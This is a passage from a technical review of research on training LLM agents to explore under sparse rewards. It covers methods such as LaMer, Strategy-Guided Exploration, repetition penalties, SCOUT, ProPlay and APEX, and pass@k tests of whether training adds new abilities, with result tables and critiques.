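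1 / [1 − (1 − εᴴ)ᴷ].

If a task requires ten correct actions and the model chooses each with probability ε, it needs on average about 128 groups of eight attempts to succeed once when ε is 0.5, but 1.2 million when ε is 0.2. Learning from other tasks may raise ε. Yang and colleagues found that early in training every attempt failed in most groups, and that the untrained model favoured actions with little effect.

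Their method, CovGPO, gives these groups a substitute signal by favouring attempts in which a larger share of steps led to a new observation. It returns to ordinary rewards as soon as one attempt in a group earns any. CovGPO outperformed several group-based methods in ALFWorld and WebShop, but a new observation is not always informative. In the code game, guessing 21 after 12 can produce a new reply that reveals nothing. When Yang and colleagues resumed failed attempts from where they had ended, those with more new observations were not significantly more likely to succeed.

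Agents can sometimes learn to solve tasks they fail at first. In *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ordinary GRPO eventually solved 8.1% of a set of software tasks on which every initial attempt had failed. This rose to 18.9% when a much larger model supplied short sections partway through failed attempts and the agent being trained continued from there. The same method raised an 8B model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, from 20.2% to 29.3%.

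Tasks can also remain hard for reasons other than a lack of useful updates. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which studied tasks without interaction, slow-learning prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. Each of the 156 slow-learning prompts contributed in at least one of the five runs. About 22% of them contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt, but the model improved slowly on them too.

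## Can a model be trained to explore?

On a hard task, an agent may take a long time to succeed by luck, and if it keeps taking the same approach, it may never succeed. Trying a different approach would help, but ordinary training seldom reinforces doing so. Suppose an agent has to fetch a file from an office and has time for only one stop. In 30% of offices the file is on the front desk, and in the rest it is in one of several hundred cabinets. The agent could read a directory that lists the right cabinet, but then it would run out of time and fail. When each attempt is scored separately, going to the desk scores 0.3 on average and reading the directory scores 0. Training therefore favours the desk, even if the agent always gets a second attempt in the same office and would be certain to succeed on it after reading the directory.

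Reading the directory is an example of exploration, which means choosing an action for what it may reveal. Some researchers want a model to explore more during training, so that it produces better attempts to reinforce. Others want the finished model to explore each new task it is given.

### Early attempts

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tests whether existing models explore without being trained to. It uses multi-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and must balance trying new options against using the best one so far. The model's prompt contains the rules and the full history of choices. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that language models do not explore reliably without substantial help.

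In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to explore. Their method, PAPRIKA, trains a model on its own attempts at many different tasks. Collecting the attempts was the slowest part, so the team also tested choosing tasks by difficulty. After three rounds on twenty questions, this beat random choice by 1.4% in average accuracy and by 3.3% in pass@4, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of four attempts.

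Jiang and colleagues object that a model trained on a fixed set of past attempts can only imitate those attempts. Their method, LaMer, trains the model while it explores.

### Credit for a useful failure

LaMer is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a model over many tasks and repeated attempts so that it learns how to explore and adapt. The approach goes back at least to 2016, when researchers used networks with an internal memory that lasted from one attempt to the next. In LaMer, text in the prompt serves as the memory:

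1. The agent attempts a task.
2. If it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
3. It starts again from the same initial state, with its earlier attempts and reflections in the prompt.
4. The trial ends when the agent succeeds or has used three attempts.

The model's weights stay fixed during a trial, so any improvement between attempts comes from the text. Afterwards, the training program gives the action at step t of attempt n the return

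G(n, t) = g(n, t) + γ g(n + 1, 0) + γ² g(n + 2, 0) + …

Here g(n, t) is the total reward from step t to the end of attempt n, and g(n + 1, 0) is the total reward of the next attempt. The discount γ, which is 0.6 by default, reduces the credit for success in later attempts. LaMer can also discount rewards within an attempt, but the examples here omit this.

In the office example with two attempts, reading the directory first now earns 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Going to the desk first still earns 0.3, because an agent that finds the desk empty has little chance of guessing the right cabinet. If the file were on the desk in 70% of offices, going there first would earn 0.7 and training would favour it again, even though reading the directory first would always lead to success by the second attempt. The discount therefore determines how much early success the agent learns to give up for information.

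The formula does not measure whether a failed first attempt was useful, so an uninformative one also earns 0.6 if the second attempt succeeds by luck. As with a single final reward, the program can identify useful actions only by comparing many trials. The agent's reflections get credit from the attempts that follow them, so training also improves how the agent writes about its mistakes.

### What changed between the first attempt and the third

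Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with LaMer, using eight trials of up to three attempts each for every task. For comparison, they trained the same model on 24 separate attempts per task, so both methods had the same maximum number of attempts. Both used GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state. The environments were the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the simulated shop WebShop, and MineSweeper. In MineSweeper, the agent opens cells on a 6 × 6 board and loses at once if it opens one of the three that hide mines.

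The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Environment | Training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

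On MineSweeper, the LaMer agent did worse than the GiGPO agent on its first attempt but far better over three. It later won 54% of the boards it had lost at first, compared with about 6% for the GiGPO agent. Its first attempt was also weaker on WebShop, so ordinary training is better in both environments if the agent gets only one try.

We would expect an agent that gives up some early success for information to start weaker, but a weaker start doesn't prove that the agent did so. The sacrifice is also not inevitable. When Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, the LaMer agent was ahead from the first attempt on MineSweeper (47.7% against 39.1%) and Sokoban (17.6% against 5.9%).

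The GiGPO agents in the table had no record of their earlier attempts, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. With past attempts and reflections in their prompts, they solved 47.9% of Sokoban puzzles, 60.4% of MineSweeper boards and 74.0% of WebShop tasks within three attempts. This reduces LaMer's lead on MineSweeper from 19 points to 14. The GiGPO agents had not been trained to use such a record, so the remaining lead includes the benefit of that training.

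Some of the improvement on MineSweeper requires no clever exploration. The mines stay in the same places, so an agent that has hit one can avoid that cell on the next attempt. The variety of the agents' attempts is better evidence of a change in behaviour. Jiang and colleagues sampled several attempts at each task and measured the entropy of the action sequences. The untrained model's attempts varied most but seldom succeeded. Ordinary training made the attempts much more alike, while LaMer preserved more variety.

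### How much does the written reflection help?

Jiang and colleagues also trained agents that kept only the record of past attempts or only the reflections. The table shows the percentage solved within three attempts.

| Kept between attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of actions and results | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

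In the two environments that hide information, the agent with only the record beat GiGPO by about 14 points. On Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, that agent did worse than GiGPO, and the entire gain came from reflections. LaMer's success on Sokoban is therefore evidence that agents can learn to correct their plans, but little evidence that they can learn to search for hidden facts.

Reflections alone worked best everywhere, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused. They can still contain poor reasoning. In one published MineSweeper example, the trained agent recommends opening a cell because it is not next to any revealed cell, then notes that the cell is next to a revealed 2.

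The best discount was 0.6 for Sokoban and WebShop and 0.9 for MineSweeper, where spending longer gathering information may help. Both methods did worse on puzzles with more boxes or mines than the agents had seen in training, but LaMer still led by about 10 points on the hardest Sokoban puzzles and 5 points on the hardest MineSweeper boards.

### The need to start again

LaMer took about twice as long to train as ordinary reinforcement learning, because each attempt in a trial has to wait for the one before it. A more basic limitation is that the environment must return to exactly the same starting state and signal whether the agent failed. The agent needs both conditions in use as well as in training to benefit from what it has learned. A simulator or a copy of a software system can meet them, but a conversation with a patient or a customer can't be reset in this way, because the patient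 will remember the first conversation and the customer may have left.

Search is a more convenient setting, since failed queries leave the documents unchanged. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) trains a search agent over a sequence of attempts with reflections between them, partly because independent attempts often repeat the same wrong answer. *MAGE* (2026) applies the idea to games against another agent whose strategy stays the same throughout the sequence. The reward comes from the final episode, so an early loss doesn't lower it if the agent learns enough from that loss to win at the end.

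### Varying the plan instead of the words

An agent can also explore more widely during training without learning to use several attempts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that exploration in ordinary training comes mainly from the random choice of each token. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature τ, the model chooses a token with probability proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is its probability at τ = 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at τ = 1, the less likely one has a probability of about 4% at τ = 0.7 and 14% at τ = 1.2.

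A higher temperature changes individual words, but the whole attempt may turn out much the same. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a phone simulator, where the agent has to save a note as a .txt file, which requires opening a drop-down menu. In 16 ordinary samples from the model, the agent tapped slightly different points on the file name and never opened the menu.

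Their method, Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE), makes three changes to the way the model acts during training:

- Before each action, the model writes a short strategy that describes what it will try.
- It writes the strategy at a high temperature, usually 1.2, and everything else at a lower one, usually 0.7.
- In some attempts, the prompt includes strategies from an earlier attempt at the same task. The model has to criticise and replace them if they failed, or take inspiration from them if they succeeded.

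With SGE, the phone agent tried several parts of the screen, including the menu. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) is based on a similar argument, but varies the model's instructions.

The table shows the percentage of unseen tasks that the agents solved in one attempt, averaged over three training runs. The coding agent can run its program, read the output and try again. The household agent rearranges objects in a simulated home, and the app agent completes tasks by calling functions in simulated apps.

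| Environment | Untrained | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coding problems | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Phone | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Household | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| Apps | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

The GRPO agents also wrote a strategy before each action, so the gains come from the mixed temperatures and the use of past strategies. Some of the test sets are small (30 phone tasks and 57 app tasks), but SGE came first in all four environments.

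Szot and colleagues tested the parts of SGE by training an 8B model on 144 coding problems that a 4B model had failed to solve in 256 attempts each. Using one temperature for the whole response gave worse results, whether high or low. Past failures helped more than past successes, which makes sense for problems with few successes to learn from. SGE programs also failed more varied sets of tests, so the agents were trying programs that behaved differently, not just rewording the same one.

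SGE needs a model that can already produce useful plans. A 600-million-parameter model stayed close to 0% with or without SGE. Writing a strategy before every action also slows the agent down. The agent reflects on past strategies only during training, so it has had no practice at using several attempts the way LaMer's agents do.

### Charging for repetition

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), by Dupty, Guo and colleagues, targets the invalid actions and loops that waste an agent's turns. The method keeps a list of everything the agent has observed during an attempt. If an action produces an observation already on the list, the agent receives a penalty of 1/40 of the reward for success. New observations earn no reward, so the agent cannot gain by seeking them for their own sake.

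If D of an attempt's L observations repeat earlier ones, the total penalty is D/40 of the success reward, and the agent has seen L − D different observations. Among attempts of equal length, a smaller penalty therefore means the agent has seen more of the environment.

ALFWorld, the household simulator, returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action. A training penalty lowers the agent's reward for each such reply after the first in an attempt, whichever action caused it. In one example, an agent trained without the penalty received this reply in 31 of its 50 steps. The penalty would have applied to 30 of those replies and totaled three-quarters of the reward for success.

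Dupty and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with PPO and the penalty. The model solved 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO. The team took those GiGPO scores from published results. When they retrained GiGPO themselves for ALFWorld, it solved 89.1% of 128 test episodes and their own agent solved 95.3%.

A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence of the penalty's effect. Two PPO agents were trained on the same ALFWorld games with the same settings, except that only one was penalized for repetition. The table shows percentages from the training attempts.

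| Training step | Measure | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Repeated observations | 66.1 | 51.5 |
| 50 | Tasks solved | 21.3 | 20.7 |
| 100 | Repeated observations | 56.9 | 40.7 |
| 100 | Tasks solved | 41.9 | 49.3 |

Repetition fell before success rose, as we would expect if wider exploration caused the later gains. In tests after step 100, the agent trained with the penalty solved 57.8% of tasks, while the agent trained without it solved 39.1%. The first agent also found the target object in 87.5% of episodes, compared with 76.6% for the second. Each setting had only one training run. The penalty also gives PPO feedback at individual steps, which could speed up learning for reasons unrelated to exploration. A comparison with a constant penalty on every step would help to separate the two effects.

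The agent trained with the penalty outperformed the retrained GiGPO agent because it searched more widely, not because it avoided invalid actions. Both agents chose valid actions about 98% of the time, but it visited 5.2 different locations per episode, compared with 3.7 for GiGPO. In failed episodes, 27% of its observations were repeats, compared with 72% for GiGPO.

The paper's measurements of repetition vary widely. In one comparison on ALFWorld, GiGPO's attempts averaged 32 steps, and 45% of its steps repeated an action or observation. In the detailed logs, the average was 15 steps, with 17% repeated observations. On WebShop, the penalty reduced repetitive steps only from 43% to 41%, so fewer loops can hardly explain the whole 13-point lead in success.

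Training became unstable when the penalty was 1/10 of the success reward, and a penalty of 1/100 had no clear effect. Like GiGPO, the method relies on exact text matches, which are less dependable outside simulators.

A repeated observation can also be informative. In the two-digit code game, if the agent guesses 12 and the reply is "one right, none misplaced", its best next guess is 13. If the code is 14, the agent gets the same reply again. The second reply identifies the code, but a program that compared only the replies would penalize the agent for the repetition.

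### Could the original model have solved the same tasks?

An agent that succeeds more often after training may have learned to solve new tasks, or it may have become more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these by giving the original model a large number of attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

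where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The formula gives the probability that k of the recorded attempts, chosen at random, include at least one success.

Yang Yue and colleagues applied this test to mathematics in *Does reinforcement learning really incentivize reasoning capacity in LLMs beyond the base model?* (2025). The trained model was ahead at small k, but the base model caught up at large k. They concluded that training had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

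Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that agents are different. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 200 search questions, then gave the original and trained models 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved at least once.

| Task | Original | Trained | Newly solved | No longer solved |
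|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

An example of the last type is a question about the nationality of a film's director, where the agent must find the director's name before looking up the nationality. On these questions, the original model did slightly better with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the trained model did better with 64 attempts. This is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics.

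Zhai and colleagues conclude that training adds new abilities specifically on tasks that need a chain of searches. But both types of search question had five gains and one loss, so these counts do not support that distinction. Mathematics may have shown no gain because the training included only search questions. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, at least five gains out of six would occur about 11% of the time. The combined result of ten gains and two losses is stronger evidence, because at least ten gains out of twelve would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

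Sixty-four failures also don't prove that a model can't solve a task. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts in about 53% of cases.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a more consistent advantage from training. They tested agents on function calling, database queries, programming with test feedback and the grid game Frozen Lake. The trained models outperformed the originals at every k up to 128, whether they were trained with GRPO, GiGPO or PPO.

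Szot and colleagues went further, to 2,048 attempts per problem on the coding tasks. With that many attempts, the original model solved 69% of the training problems at least once. SGE solved 73% with a single attempt, and the best of the other training methods solved 64%. However, the models had practised on these problems. On unseen coding problems, SGE solved 29.2% with a single attempt, but the comparisons with many attempts did not cover those problems.

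The ceiling also depends on how the original model makes its attempts. SGE's two temperatures raised the original model's pass@16, and showing it a failed strategy with the test results could raise its chances of success further. A fairer test of new ability would give the original model the same help in all 2,048 attempts.

These results may be less contradictory than they look. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts has a 12% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and an 87% chance in 2,048. The original models that trailed at 128 attempts might therefore have caught up with more. The comparison becomes meaningless with unlimited attempts, because unrestricted sampling gives every possible text some probability, and the original model would eventually produce any solution. Experiments can still test whether a trained model solves tasks that the original model fails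 within a practical number of attempts, and the evidence suggests that it often does.

Such gains do not require any new kind of action. Suppose a task needs ten correct choices in a row and training raises the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of success in one attempt rises from about 0.1% to 35%. With 64 attempts, the original model has a 6% chance of solving the task at least once, and the trained model is almost certain to solve it.

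Zhu and colleagues found evidence of this on command-line tasks. The original model assigned the trained model's individual actions almost as high a probability as its own, but whole successful attempts were far more probable under the trained model. Zhai and colleagues also attribute their gains to more frequent use of strategies the original model already had. Adding a reward for finding new combinations of documents did not help. On the questions that needed a chain of searches, the model gained four problems and lost three.

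### Fewer turns, smaller gains

The trained agents' advantage also depended on how many turns they had. Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B eight attempts at each task and varied the turn limit. The last column shows results for BudgetMix, their version of GRPO that varies the turn limit during training and tells the model how many turns remain.

| Environment | Share of full turn limit | Original | GRPO | BudgetMix |
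|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Programming | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| Programming | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Function calling | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Function calling | 100% | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Database queries | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| Database queries | 100% | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

With a quarter of the turns, the model trained with ordinary GRPO was no better than the original model in any of these environments, and it was clearly worse in programming. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues compared the two models' next actions from the same points in an attempt. The trained model did better in only 43% of cases on Frozen Lake and 47% in programming. After they introduced an error, it did better in 66% and 67%, respectively. Training had improved the agents' ability to recover from mistakes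 more than their ability to avoid them.

That skill is useful when a wrong move wastes only a turn, but it helps little when an agent deletes a database or sends a payment. BudgetMix makes early decisions matter more because an agent with few turns has little time to recover. On Frozen Lake, rewarding each action according to its exact value also helped when turns were tightly limited, but calculating those values requires a complete model of the game.

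## Can the cost of trial and error be reduced?

A limit on turns counts every turn equally, but a model may write ten words in one turn and a thousand in the next. The environment adds other costs. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), which trains a search agent to work within any stated limit, counts search calls because each one costs orders of magnitude more than generating the equivalent text. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) adds delays, penalties for failure, and waiting periods before a tool works again. Outside a simulator, some actions also do irreversible damage. A penalty in the reward does not prevent the first such mistake, because the agent has to make it before training can discourage it.

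### A budget for one study

The project that trained models to take notes on unfamiliar websites published enough detail for a rough budget. To collect its first examples, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro explore each of 20 websites three times and kept the best notes for each. The explorations they kept averaged 374.8 steps, with 3,322.4 tokens of page text and actions per step. If the rejected ones were equally long, the total is

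20 websites × 3 attempts × 374.8 steps × 3,322.4 tokens ≈ 75 million tokens.

Scoring the notes took extra work because another agent had to answer the 600 training questions with each of the three sets of notes, for a total of 1,800 attempts. On the later test sites, an agent with notes took about 20 steps per question. At that rate, scoring would take about 36,000 steps, compared with about 22,500 for the explorations. Zhang and colleagues avoided GRPO partly because it would have required this scoring throughout training. Exploration also took time in the environment, and they allowed up to 12 hours for one site.

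### Letting a small network go first

One way to save is to have something cheaper make the early mistakes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, argue that the cost of exploration is the main obstacle for language models in unfamiliar games. Every token requires a pass through billions of parameters, and the model chooses it from a vocabulary of more than 30,000, even when the game has only four moves. Their method, SCOUT, has three stages:

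1. A "scout", a neural network with about 10,000 parameters, learns the game by reinforcement learning on an ordinary processor. It receives the state of the game as numbers, without any text.
2. The trained scout plays 4,000 games. A program turns each one into a dialogue, leaving the space for reasoning blank, and the language model learns to imitate the moves.
3. The language model trains on its own attempts with PPO for 200 steps, and now has to write its reasoning.

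The researchers trained scouts with PPO and with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action, and used the better scout for each game. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The cube has two squares along each edge, and the Sudoku grid is 4 × 4. In 2048, where players merge numbered tiles, the score is the highest tile divided by 2,048.

| Game | Untrained | PPO alone | After imitation | After all stages | Better scout | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
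|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 2048 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Frozen Lake, slippery | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Sokoban, one box | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Sokoban, two boxes | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Rubik's Cube, three turns from solved | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
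| Sudoku | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Across all ten game settings, SCOUT raised the 3B model's average from 0.18 to 0.86, while PPO alone reached 0.38. The other models, from 0.5B to 7B, ended with averages between 0.81 and 0.88. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.60 without training on these games, and about four-fifths of its deficit came from the cube.

Imitation produced most of the improvement on the cube, but on Sudoku most of it came from the final stage. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the rules of Sudoku from the scout but still had to learn to plan. They also tried weak scouts, whose training they had stopped a tenth of the way through. With a scout that solved 55% of Sudoku puzzles, the language model still reached 98%. On the cube, a scout that scored 34% led to a final score of 60%, compared with 90% with a good scout.

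The researchers measured the saving in computation on one task, the cube three turns from solved. PPO alone used 24.0 GPU-hours, while SCOUT used 9.6, with 1.6 for imitation and 8.0 for PPO. Training the scout took about ten minutes and no GPU. Both language models went through the same 200 steps of PPO, so the 60% saving came from using less computation per step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shorter text, because the model had learned from examples with blank reasoning. Attempts may also have been shorter because they ended once the cube was solved. The saving is larger relative to results, since PPO alone produced a model that solved only 14% of cubes.

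A scout is enough for playing just one of these games, but a language model can hold several skills at once. A single 3B model imitated scouts from five games and then trained on those games one after another. It averaged 0.91, about the same as models trained separately on those games. Without the scouts, the same training sequence reached 0.37.

### Where would a small explorer fail?

SCOUT reduces the compute needed for each trial, but not the number of trials, because the scout practises in addition to the language model. This suits a simulator that can run thousands of games a minute. If each trial involved a customer, a laboratory sample or a live database, the scout's extra trials would make training more expensive and more dangerous.

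The scout also needs a short list of possible actions and a state that fits into a row of numbers. In WebShop, an agent has to type search queries and read product descriptions, which a network with 10,000 parameters cannot do. In the household simulator ALFWorld, a programmer could number the available commands. But the scout would have no built-in knowledge that a microwave heats food, and it would probably take a very long time to get its first reward by chance.

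Wang and colleagues limit their method, SCOUT, to games whose states are unfamiliar to a language model. They measured this with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token. A Sokoban board uses seven symbols, so random guessing among them would give a perplexity of 7, but the language model's perplexity was 164. On text from WebShop and ALFWorld it was 12 and 6, far below the size of the vocabulary. Language models can already make useful predictions in these two environments, and the researchers did not test SCOUT there.

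Hidden information is also a problem for the scout, because it sees only the current state. That is enough in Sokoban, but in the two-digit code game the scout would need the whole history as input. Wang and colleagues tested a version that receives images, which they describe as partially observed. It raised success on Sokoban from 57% with PPO alone to 95%. But a picture of a Sokoban board still shows where everything is, so this mostly tests the ability to read images.

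### Learning a website before the first task

An agent can also explore in advance and use what it learns for many tasks. The website notes are based on this idea. During training, the reward for the notes was how much they improved performance on later questions. Zhang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate Gemini's best explorations. Then, for two rounds, the model explored the training sites itself, and they trained it on the explorations that earned the highest rewards. The final model chooses what to read, although a program first sorts the site's pages into groups and ranks them by their links.

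The table shows how often Qwen3-30B answered questions correctly on unfamiliar websites, in percent, depending on who wrote its notes.

| Author of the notes | WebWalker | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 22.0 | 41.1 |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 19.5 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-30B after imitation | 38.2 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-30B after all training | 40.9 | 57.4 |

The untrained model performed slightly worse with its own notes, so exploring does not help by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that such notes were often noisy or contained invented guidance. Longer notes helped only up to a certain length. On game websites, lengthening them from 4,000–8,000 tokens to 8,000–16,000 raised accuracy from 31% to 40%, but lengthening them from 16,000–32,000 to 32,000–64,000 lowered it by about one percentage point.

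Notes also reduced the average number of steps per question, from 24.3 to 20.1 on WebWalker. If the trained model explores for as long as Gemini did, about 375 steps, it has to answer 89 questions about a site before the steps saved match the steps used to explore. The tests had only about 32 questions per site, so in that setting the notes improved accuracy but did not save steps overall. Notes are more worthwhile when several agents share them. Notes from another trained model, Seed-OSS-36B, raised the accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-14B by 18.3 points across two kinds of website.

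### Training without any reward

Rats that have wandered through a maze without food find their way quickly once food appears, which the psychologist Edward Tolman called latent learning. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks for a similar effect in language models. Training used GRPO in two phases. The first gave every answer an advantage of 1, right or wrong, and the second used real rewards. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the mathematics score is an average over six tests. In AndroidControl-High, the model is given an overall goal and must choose the next action on a phone.

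| Model and task | Untrained | No reward | Reward only | No reward, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, AndroidControl-High | 38.6 | 49.1 | 45.4 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AndroidControl-High | 56.9 | 56.2 | 50.9 | 51.0 |

Training without rewards improved all six models in the mathematics experiments but made Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads screenshots, worse on several tests. Its score fell by 0.7 points on AndroidControl-High and 1.9 points on a set of web tasks, and the share of simpler phone tasks on which it chose the right type of action fell from 83.1% to 78.6%. It gained 3.6 points on desktop tasks. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this model already had a good policy, so the updates acted as noise. Training with real rewards lowered its AndroidControl-High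 score more, by six points.

The models probably did not learn anything like the layout of a maze. The training data were fixed questions and screenshots, and the reward rules for the screen tasks compare an action with a recorded answer. Unlike a rat in a maze, the models received no information about where each action led.

The training formula allows a more ordinary explanation. Giving every answer the same advantage would normally leave the model unchanged on average, because its probabilities must add up to 1. But the formula divides each answer's contribution by its length. At the first update on a batch, this has the same average effect as giving an answer of L tokens a reward of 1/L, so the method favours short answers. That could raise scores if it keeps the model from rambling or reaching the length limit.

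Xiong and colleagues prove that performance cannot fall, but they assume that the policy has already shifted from its starting point towards better tokens. At the start of training there has been no shift, so their formula returns the same policy.

The extra phase also helped only slightly in mathematics, adding between 0.4 and 3.1 points over rewards alone. The scores come from the point in each run that did best on the tests themselves, which makes small gains look more reliable than they are. If both phases ran for the 500 steps listed, the two-phase models also had twice as much training. The method saves the work of checking answers, but the model still has to generate them. With 256 questions per step and four answers to each, 500 steps produce 512,000 answers of up to 3,072 tokens each, or at most 1.6 billion tokens in total.

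### Planning from experience with fixed weights

Agents with fixed weights avoid training altogether. In *ProPlay* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent builds a graph of procedures, such as boiling water or measuring a temperature, with arrows showing which procedure followed which in earlier attempts. Before each task, the language model reads the graph and writes a plan. The agent may depart from the plan during the task, and afterwards it adds to the graph any new procedures that worked.

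Each arrow from procedure i to procedure j has a record,

c(i → j) = Σₖ Rₖ φ(taskₖ),

where the sum covers earlier attempts that used the arrow, Rₖ is the reward and φ turns a task description into a vector. The agent ranks the arrows by the cosine similarity between this record and the vector for the new task. In other words, it prefers steps that earned rewards on similar tasks.

With GPT-4.1-mini and one try per task, ProPlay solved 37.4% of tasks in ScienceWorld, the simulator of science experiments. The best alternative, which extracts written rules from past attempts, solved 36.3%. ProPlay also came first on τ-Bench's customer-service tasks (85.5% against 84.9%) and on PlanCraft, a set of crafting problems (44.4% against 43.3%). These leads are only about three tasks out of 270, one out of 165 and two out of 187, so they are weak evidence that ProPlay is better than the runner-up. ProPlay's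 lead over an agent without memory, which solved 27.0% of ScienceWorld tasks, is much clearer.

Removing the arrows lowered ProPlay's ScienceWorld score to 32.2%, and forcing the agent to follow its plan lowered it to 32.6%. Plans with higher similarity scores were not more likely to succeed, which Ma and colleagues attribute to common steps that fit almost any task. The formula also doesn't penalize failed attempts, because an attempt with a reward of zero adds nothing to the record and cosine similarity ignores the record's size. A step that worked once in twenty attempts can therefore score as high as one that worked every time.

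ProPlay mostly reuses what has worked, which risks what *APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls exploration collapse. In the paper's maze experiment, an agent that reflected on its past attempts settled on a route to a reward of 40. It never found a reward of 80, which an agent without memory sometimes reached by accident.

APEX keeps a map of milestones, such as finding a lamp or opening a chest, and of what must come before each. Every few attempts, the language model searches the records for options that the agent noticed but never tried, and adds them to the map. The agent tries new milestones first. For the others, it draws a random number for each from a normal distribution with

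mean = average reward so far, standard deviation = √(variance of reward ÷ number of visits),

and pursues the milestone with the highest draw. Suppose one milestone has averaged 10 over 16 visits with a variance of 4, and another has averaged 8 over four visits with a variance of 16. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 2, so the agent picks the second about one time in six. The fewer visits a milestone has had, the more often it gets another chance.

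The table gives average scores over the last five of 50 attempts at four text adventure games, all with Gemini 3 Flash.

| Game | No memory | Reflection | Best other method | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 39.8 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 73.0 |
| Pentari | 6.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 46.0 |
| Deephome | 17.2 | 29.6 | 56.8 | 103.4 |
| Ztuu | 0.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |

APEX scored highest in all nine games that Li and colleagues tested. Without the search for untried options, its score fell from 46 to 24 in Pentari and from 29 to 5 in Ztuu. Its Zork1 score of 73.0 may be partly due to tuning, since it matches the score for updating the map every two attempts, while the default of every five gave 70.2. APEX can add only options that already appear somewhere in the agent's records.

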